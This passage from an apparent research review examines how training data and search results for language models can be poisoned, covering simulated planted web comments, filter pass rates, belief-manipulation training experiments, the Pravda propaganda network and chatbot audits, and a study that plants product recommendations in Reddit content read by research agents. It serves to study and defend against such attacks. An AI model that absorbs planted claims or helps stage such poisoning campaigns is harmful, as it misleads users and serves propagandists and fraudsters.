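The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

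The 0.13% figure is probably too high for a real campaign. It includes every page with a comment system, but in a separate count only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. The simulation also left out spam filters and moderators, which would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently.

### Why 250 comments may not be enough

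At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 planted comments into the training data. About 6,300 of those pages would have comment sections. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They take the target of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor needed about that many documents at every model size they tested.

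But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only 3% as much text as 250 of the documents. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, which contained over ten times as much text as the 250 comments. If the amount of text matters, matching their 250 documents would take about 8,400 comments, and therefore about 6 million pages, but 250 comments might be enough if the number of documents is what matters. No experiment has settled this for text as short as a comment.

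Souly and colleagues' documents also contained gibberish, which a moderator would notice in a comment more easily than praise for a car brand.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on many websites, don't work as a route into training data. Common Crawl saves a page without running its scripts, and most online advertisements load through scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than text written by advertisers.

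Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The rewriting removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph, random characters survived in 1.2% of them, the trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65.3%.

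Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase, but poorly against belief manipulation. It could even make models more likely to retain a false claim, because rewriting each page several times would vary the claim's wording, and varied wording helped models retain facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

### Effects on trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They mixed in short statements that favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with a separate model for each pair. They then measured how often the model gave a new statement of the same kind a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models favored the chosen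 company 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it made up different shares of the training tokens.

| Parameters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
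| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the smallest share of poisoned text, larger models shifted more. They also trained on more text, so the same share gave them more poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on between 250,000 and 300,000 poisoned tokens. They shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model had trained on eleven times as much ordinary text.

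This is some evidence that belief manipulation, like a backdoor, depends more on the amount of poisoned text than on its share of the training data. It is weak because the models differed in size as well as in training data, and larger models may learn more from each example. The claims were also opinions about companies, and a larger crawl may do less to correct opinions than to correct factual errors.

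The amounts of poisoned text were large compared with what comments could supply. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, equal to roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. By HALFLIFE's estimate, an attacker would have to try posting on nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the data.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after tuning (2.6 points compared with 2.3). Each score is based on only 20 test statements per pair of companies, so shifts this small may be noise.

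These results are more reassuring than those of the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, which might explain the difference. The amount of poison doesn't explain it, since Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 50 times as much per comparison at the 0.1% share. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and it is unknown whether the weakening continues at that scale.

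### What the filters check

Filters for training data mostly judge a page by its language, length, repetition, and resemblance to pages that people consider good. They do not check whether the page's claims are true. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested filters on text that people had published to interfere with AI training. Some opponents of AI run "tarpits", which feed crawlers endless pages of meaningless text to waste their time. Others use a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. In Common Crawl's snapshots from the first half of 2026, the researchers found 564 different documents from three such sites. Only 14 came from the service, and the rest were tarpit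 pages. They also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one tarpit page, from 2025. The page was nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

Human checkers found errors in about two-thirds of the service's output. A standard filter for training code still accepted 93.6% of the code, close to the 95.0% it accepted from ordinary public repositories. Filtering reduced the share of code with errors only from 66.5% to 65.2%. Three common text filtering systems kept 0.1%, 13% and 51% of the text. Most of the rejections came from one rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule rejected an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. A program that rates pages for educational value gave the faulty text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages. The researchers did not train models on any of this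 material, so its effect is unknown.

Filters still keep out a lot of planted text, simply because they reject most of the web. The two standard systems examined in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) keep 13% and 2.1% of Common Crawl's tokens. But the paper also found that large enough models, trained for long enough, do better without filtering. It estimates that this would hold for a full-size crawl at about 10^30 computing operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs. If developers dropped their filters, 2.4% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment under HALFLIFE's assumptions, 18 times as many as now.

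Mohri and colleagues say their finding does not hold for false text that looks like good text, but they think Common Crawl contains little of it. To check, they had a language model classify pages related to exam questions. For astronomy questions, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by about 14 to 1. This result supports learning from many sources, at least on textbook subjects. However, their crawl predates 2023, and an organised campaign to plant false text would choose subjects with fewer accurate pages.

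Filters built to find poison can do much better than general ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) caught an average of 98% of poisoned examples across 19 attacks on image-and-text data, while wrongly removing 5% of clean ones. But a filter for images and captions can compare one with the other, which isn't possible for a web page that contains only text. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that filters remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive defences that clean the data.

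Graf and colleagues propose using information about where text came from. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare snapshots to spot newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts and limit how often people post. Any of these measures would make it harder to plant text, without anyone deciding which claims are true. However, removing comments would also remove the corrections that readers sometimes post under an article.

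Checking the claims themselves is harder to automate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had six language models look for the errors in the faulty text and code, and the models agreed much less with the human checkers than the checkers did with each other. The researchers suggest that developers also watch for sites that people openly describe as poisoned, since all three sites had appeared in Reddit posts. However, none of the Reddit posts they collected mentioned two other sites, both run by the developer of another tarpit. The researchers found another 4,353 documents on those two sites, far more than the first three had supplied.

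## The Pravda network: state propaganda in training data and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Its pages are on the live web, where crawlers and search engines can collect them, whereas the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied were simulated. Researchers have looked for the network's claims in chatbot answers and in Common Crawl, and they disagree about how much effect it has had.

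### A network with few readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, the network has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. NewsGuard found 207 provably false claims on the sites, including that the United States runs secret bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. The sites publish nothing original; software copies material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it, and often posts the same article on many sites.

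NewsGuard reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, extrapolated that figure in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) from what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025. Those sites published between 3 and 1,112 articles each, with an average of 213. At that rate, the 97 distinct sites it had identified, some with several web addresses, would publish over 20,000 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year.

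The true rate was probably higher, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States. That site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the other ten combined. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* later reported more than 3.7 million articles, using data taken from the sites. This supports the scale of the estimate but does not justify using it as a count for 2024.

Very few people read what the Pravda network publishes. Its site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and its median Telegram channel had eight subscribers.

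### Whether AI models are the intended audience

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience is software. The project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material to make language models more likely to repeat a particular narrative. The material could reach a model through its training data or live search.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. Their managers seem to make little effort to attract readers, but Viginum found that they use search engine optimisation, which helps automated crawlers find and rank pages. NewsGuard also cites a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Kremlin propagandist, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change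 worldwide AI".

A low-budget automated operation might also produce shoddy sites without readers even if it weren't targeting AI, and search engine optimisation also helps sites reach people. The American Sunlight Project itself gives two other possible motives: saturating the web so that other sites cite the material, and exposing people to the same claim in several places. The first has had some success. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

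The timing is weaker evidence because the sources disagree about when the network began. The American Sunlight Project dates its creation to February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Dougan's speech shows that at least one propagandist has this aim, but not that the network's managers share it or that the method works.

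### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four of the most popular chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

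| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading or malicious | Neutral, with a yes-or-no answer |
| When an answer counts as false | It repeats the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | It confirms the claim |
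| False answers | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits found links to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates, so most of the gap in false answers must have other causes.

The two studies worded their prompts differently. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which doesn't assume that the ban happened (appendix *Full list of prompts and an example of a request*, 2025). They report that this question drew no links to Pravda (appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025). Besides leading questions, NewsGuard used malicious prompts intended to produce misinformation, some with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

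NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, so the wording of the questions does not fully explain the results.

The stricter definition of a false answer also matters, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. If every answer in Alyukov and colleagues' audit that linked to Pravda counted as false, even those that rejected the claim, the rate would rise from 5% to 12%. Some answers without such links may also have repeated a claim with a warning, but the published figures don't show how many.

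The choice of chatbots could account for some of the remaining difference. The later audit included only four of NewsGuard's ten, and results varied a lot among those four. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while Microsoft's Copilot supplied almost all the links to Pravda. The later audit also came almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies had time to react.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published scoring rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, but as false if it only adds a caution.

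More seriously, NewsGuard's 33% does not measure the network's influence. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used Pravda articles without showing it. But the network only republishes claims from Russian sources, and a chatbot can find the same claims there. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, only four answers used Pravda links to support a false claim.

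Their reassuring figure is also limited because they asked only 13 questions, all in English, and repeating a question eight times does little to show how a chatbot would answer others. Even the answers that rejected a claim were not always helpful. Of the 30 that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, about a third presented its articles as part of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

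### Data voids

A data void is a topic with few credible pages, so poor sources dominate search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They reason that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 from questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced few or no links.

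NewsGuard's staff also blame data voids. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids*, published four months before Alyukov and colleagues' paper, that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, gives a similar explanation in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

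The disagreement is mainly about intent. Sadeghi argues that propagandists exploit the voids deliberately. After a Russian attack on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media announced the death of a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist, and several chatbots repeated the story. An invented event creates a void because no honest reporter has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. They would expect such a campaign to concentrate on obscure topics, but Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

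The two explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. A network that publishes on everything doesn't need to choose its targets, because its pages will be most visible wherever there are few others. In the earlier voting example, six planted pages usually defeated eleven honest sites but rarely 35. This pattern also fits tests that Sadeghi cites, in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable pages than English.

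However, counting links can't show whether grooming has worked through training data, because a model that learned a claim from Pravda during training could repeat it without a link.

### From the archive to the model

In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for the network directly in training data. It found that Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages.

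Each Common Crawl release covers about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a release even if they were all in the same one. They could make up a much larger share of the pages on subjects that few other sites cover, and the experiments on contradictory claims suggest that the share within a subject is what matters.

DFRLab expects the pages to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for obscure subjects, but developers' filters would remove many of the pages before training. If Pravda's pages passed the filters at the same 7.2% rate as the unaltered pages in Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 2,900 of the 40,000 would remain. Removing near-duplicates would cut that number further, but would miss translations of the same article. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a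 large model, but that finding was about planting a backdoor, not changing a model's answers about world events.

DFRLab tested whether a model had learned from archived propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could produce the rest. The test used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article in which RT, a Russian state outlet, spread the false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, so it may have entered the training data more than once.

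This is strong evidence that the article's text was in Llama's training data. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would endorse the claim, because a base model can continue a text it has memorised even if other training text contradicts it. DFRLab argues that the article could have an unusually large effect because there is little non-Russian reporting on the subject. But Alyukov and colleagues count the same claim among those that mainstream media have widely covered and debunked.

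By contrast, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any material from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or each page may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment suggests that a model can also learn a claim without memorising the page it appeared on.

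This test is not yet possible for Pravda itself. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab had no newer base model that was large enough. Its audit therefore shows that Pravda's pages are available to developers, but not that any model has learned from them.

Whether propaganda ends up in training data seems to depend a lot on luck. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content, load their articles through scripts, so Common Crawl saved empty pages (it missed most online advertisements for the same reason). But Glassbridge's sites also carry paid press releases that load without scripts. In one of these, a Chinese state broadcaster announced its documentary about the Iraq War, and Llama could reproduce the release almost word for word.

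Once a model has learned propaganda, corrective training or restarting from an earlier copy of the model might fix it. DFRLab states that complete retraining is the only fix, but it offers no test of this claim, which is too strong. Even complete retraining would fail unless the developer first removed the propaganda from the data. Nobody seems to have compared these options on real propaganda.

### Audits from 2026

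In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported on research into chatbots' use of Russian sources. The research was probably a study by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) ("AI reproduces Russian fakes") summarised the same week. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that is separate from the Pravda network. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

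Reporters Without Borders examined access to banned outlets through chatbots. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots gave users content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. This finding concerns sanctions more than accuracy, since a chatbot can quote RT while rejecting its claims.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested data voids most directly. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. When it did, Claude presented the claim as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. These figures are far above Alyukov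 and colleagues' 5%, but GDI chose only questions for which good sources were scarce, so they don't measure how chatbots perform in ordinary use.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying it had found no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Asking each question once, as NewsGuard did in its audit, can therefore give an unreliable picture of a single chatbot.

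DFRLab considers propaganda in live search easier to deal with than propaganda in training data, because developers can block the sites. GDI tested blocking on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions (10 and 13), and the sample was too small to show a difference.

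Sadeghi reports a similar pattern from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sources. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes combining a list of unreliable sites with a database of false claims. NewsGuard sells filters for this problem, so it has a commercial interest. If a question or answer matches a claim in the database, the model receives NewsGuard's correction. The database could work where blocking sites fails, but only after someone has debunked the claim, which is likely to take longest on subjects that few credible sources cover.

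## Chatbots that search the live web: audits and planted posts

The Pravda audits tested chatbots only on false claims, so they don't show whether live search makes chatbots more accurate overall. Researchers measure that by asking a model the same questions with and without search, and accuracy differs greatly on questions about recent events.

### The same models with and without search

In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. A language model wrote each question from several articles on one event, and a person checked it. In the runs with search, models could search up to five times and open up to five pages.

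| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |

The small Qwen model did more than twice as well with search as any of the large models did without it. Some of the correct answers without search were informed guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was the CIA.

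The search tool can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's search tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% with Anthropic's. The companies disclose too little about these tools to explain the difference.

Search also helps with older facts that a model could have learned in training. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; latest results August 2026) asked models 783 questions about facts from before their knowledge cutoffs and allowed two searches for each. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%. Another 288 questions, such as who currently runs a company, had answers that had changed since the models were trained. With search available, four models got 61–71% of these right, but they got none right when they chose not to search.

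Kale examined errors that models made on these newer facts after searching. Outdated or poor sources caused 40–53% of these errors, and badly worded search queries caused most of the rest. Models rarely misread a good source. The same models scored 85–91% when a separate program gave them a summary of the top two Google results, which means that much of the remaining error came from the search rather than the model's reading.

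Search corrected 295 of Claude Haiku's wrong answers but made 33 of its right answers wrong. Kale also reports that search made all the models overconfident, but the figures don't fully support this. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had always claimed complete certainty, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 9.3 points on average. The reported gap between confidence and accuracy is 17 points, so some of it must come from underconfidence.

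Search should also help with obscure subjects, because models often fail to learn rarely mentioned facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions about little-known people and things in its search test for this reason. For such subjects, Mousavi and colleagues also got better results from giving a model the right page than from training it on that page. However, a planted page also has the fewest other pages to compete with on these subjects.

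Models with search are also more likely to answer questions they should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but reduced how often models declined to answer unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

### Fewer refusals, more false answers

NewsGuard has repeatedly tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Each audit uses ten claims, and Euronews reports that testers word each claim in neutral, leading and malicious styles, as in the Pravda audit. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten chatbots a year apart.

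| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Over that year, the chatbots gained live search and stopped declining to answer. They repeated more false claims but also debunked more. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

Whether the chatbots got better or worse on these questions depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a false answer as w units, the total harm per 100 questions was 31 + 18w in 2024 and 35w in 2025. The 2024 results were therefore better if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a refusal (w > 31/17).

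Even with equally good sources, chatbots would have given more false answers once they stopped refusing questions. In 2024, they answered 69% of questions, and 26% of those answers were false. If they had answered every question with the same error rate, the share of questions that received false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual rise to 35%. The rest may come from unreliable pages that the chatbots found through search, as NewsGuard believes. But the questions that chatbots used to refuse may also have been harder than average, and NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit. Because refusals disappeared as search arrived, the audits can't separate these causes.

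NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims "more than 28%" of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May, but its web page for that edition gives no overall rate. Each audit uses only ten claims, so one or two difficult ones can change the result by several points. The fall from 35% to 28% is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

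### How the choice of questions affects the results

The news benchmark and the audits seem to give different results for live search mainly because they use different questions, so the same chatbot could do very well on the benchmark and badly in an audit. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan took most of their articles from a list of about 100 reputable outlets, so good pages existed for their questions. NewsGuard starts from false claims that are already spreading. In its June 2025 audit, it found that reliable information on breaking news was often scarce or came later than the false claims.

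Neither set of questions represents ordinary use, and how much search helps or harms overall depends on how often people ask about false claims. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 questions about recent news concern a false claim. If search raises accuracy on the other 990 from 20% to 80%, it produces 594 more correct answers. If it raises the rate of false answers on the 10 from 18% to 35%, it produces about two more false answers. By this count search helps far more than it harms, but the count treats every error as equally harmful, and propagandists choose subjects where a false answer is useful to them.

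NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with the ordinary search engines many people would use instead. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

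To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This standard was lenient, since one accurate link was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of theirs.

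About a quarter of the answers in NPR's test were wrong or muddled, and slightly more than 28% in NewsGuard's January audit were false. NPR used no malicious prompts and tested fewer chatbots, which should have made its results look better, but it also counted muddled answers as failures. Despite the similar figures, NPR's headline says that chatbots did "surprisingly well", whereas NewsGuard's reports describe a serious failure. Much of this contrast comes from what each organisation compared the chatbots with.

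Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context. Some did, but in places where readers were likely to miss it. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in its sixth paragraph, and again at the end, that it could find no official confirmation.

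Published corrections help only sometimes. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But when the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims it had investigated, several models repeated misinformation before and after the charity published its findings.

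### A sentence added to a Reddit thread

The audits measure how chatbots handle false claims that are already online. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested how much a single new comment could change the output of agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch restaurants and cancelling an internet contract. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

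The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or business to one page per topic. They posted nothing online. For each agent, they chose the page with user-written content that its searches had returned most often. If a search did not return that page, the agent did not receive the added text.

| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
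| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented item, when search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The success rate over all runs was 22–37%. The paper's abstract gives it as 38–51% of reports, which covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered page.

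Such a short text could have this effect partly because the agents did not read the whole thread. Reddit blocks simple programs from downloading its pages, so the agents saw only a search engine's extract of about 25 words, and the planted text made up about a third of the result. In another test, the researchers gave the agents full threads and added about 130 words to up to three pages per topic. The planted text then made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports still named the invented item.

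The agents also drew on fewer sources than their many searches suggest. On average, they retrieved between 6 and 28 different pages per question, and 17–23% of the pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public can post or edit. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Changing one page that agents often retrieve can therefore affect the answers to many questions, including ones the attacker did not predict.

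A search engine ranks pages largely by how well they match the query, and a false page can match as well as a true one. A comment on an established thread also benefits from the thread's existing rank, so the poster doesn't need to build a site that ranks well. None of the three agents checked whether the added sentence was true. OmniThink was the most resistant, but only because it kept the passages most similar to its query and so sometimes discarded the planted one.

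Success varied by topic. When searches returned the altered page, agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. Searches about weight-loss supplements never returned the altered page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those results.

These rates are for recommendations, and the rates for false facts may be lower. A chatbot can add a made-up restaurant to a list without contradicting any other page, but a false date or election result would usually contradict pages that give the true one.

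The experiment also did not account for moderators, who might delete a real comment before a search engine recorded it, or for newer models, which may be less likely than GPT-4o-mini to accept false text. On the other hand, the researchers always put their text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to use it. They could not test commercial systems without publishing false text, but they did count the sources those systems cited. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations were to sites with user-written content, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. If those citations reflect what the systems read, Google's is much more exposed to this kind of attack.

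After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks on their groups. The researchers then tested one agent on 460 questions adapted from such groups. The agent named a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports.

### Organised campaigns

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems has carried out a similar attack on a real search engine. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president had bitten him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this cause and date of death to people who asked whether the president was dead.

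The original post was an obvious joke. It gave the vice president's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. The summary that AdNews quotes kept the name, date and cause of death but left out the details that would have warned a reader. Journalists cover American presidents heavily but don't normally publish articles stating that the president is still alive, so pages that directly addressed the question may have been scarce, even though thousands of others implied the correct answer. AdNews does not report how long the error lasted or how many people saw it.

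Better-funded campaigns can produce far more text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about 100 reports, with more than half a million words in total, in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian reported that the aim was to make chatbots argue in Israel's favor. The amount of text doesn't show that the campaign worked, and a single comment on a popular thread might influence chatbots' answers more than a hundred reports on a site that doesn't appear in search results.

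The same method could put a fraudster's phone number into an answer about customer support. Searches for such questions often return forum threads, and a user who calls the number may have no reason to doubt it. The Cornell experiments tested only invented products and services, so they do not show how often this would work.

### Blocking and correcting

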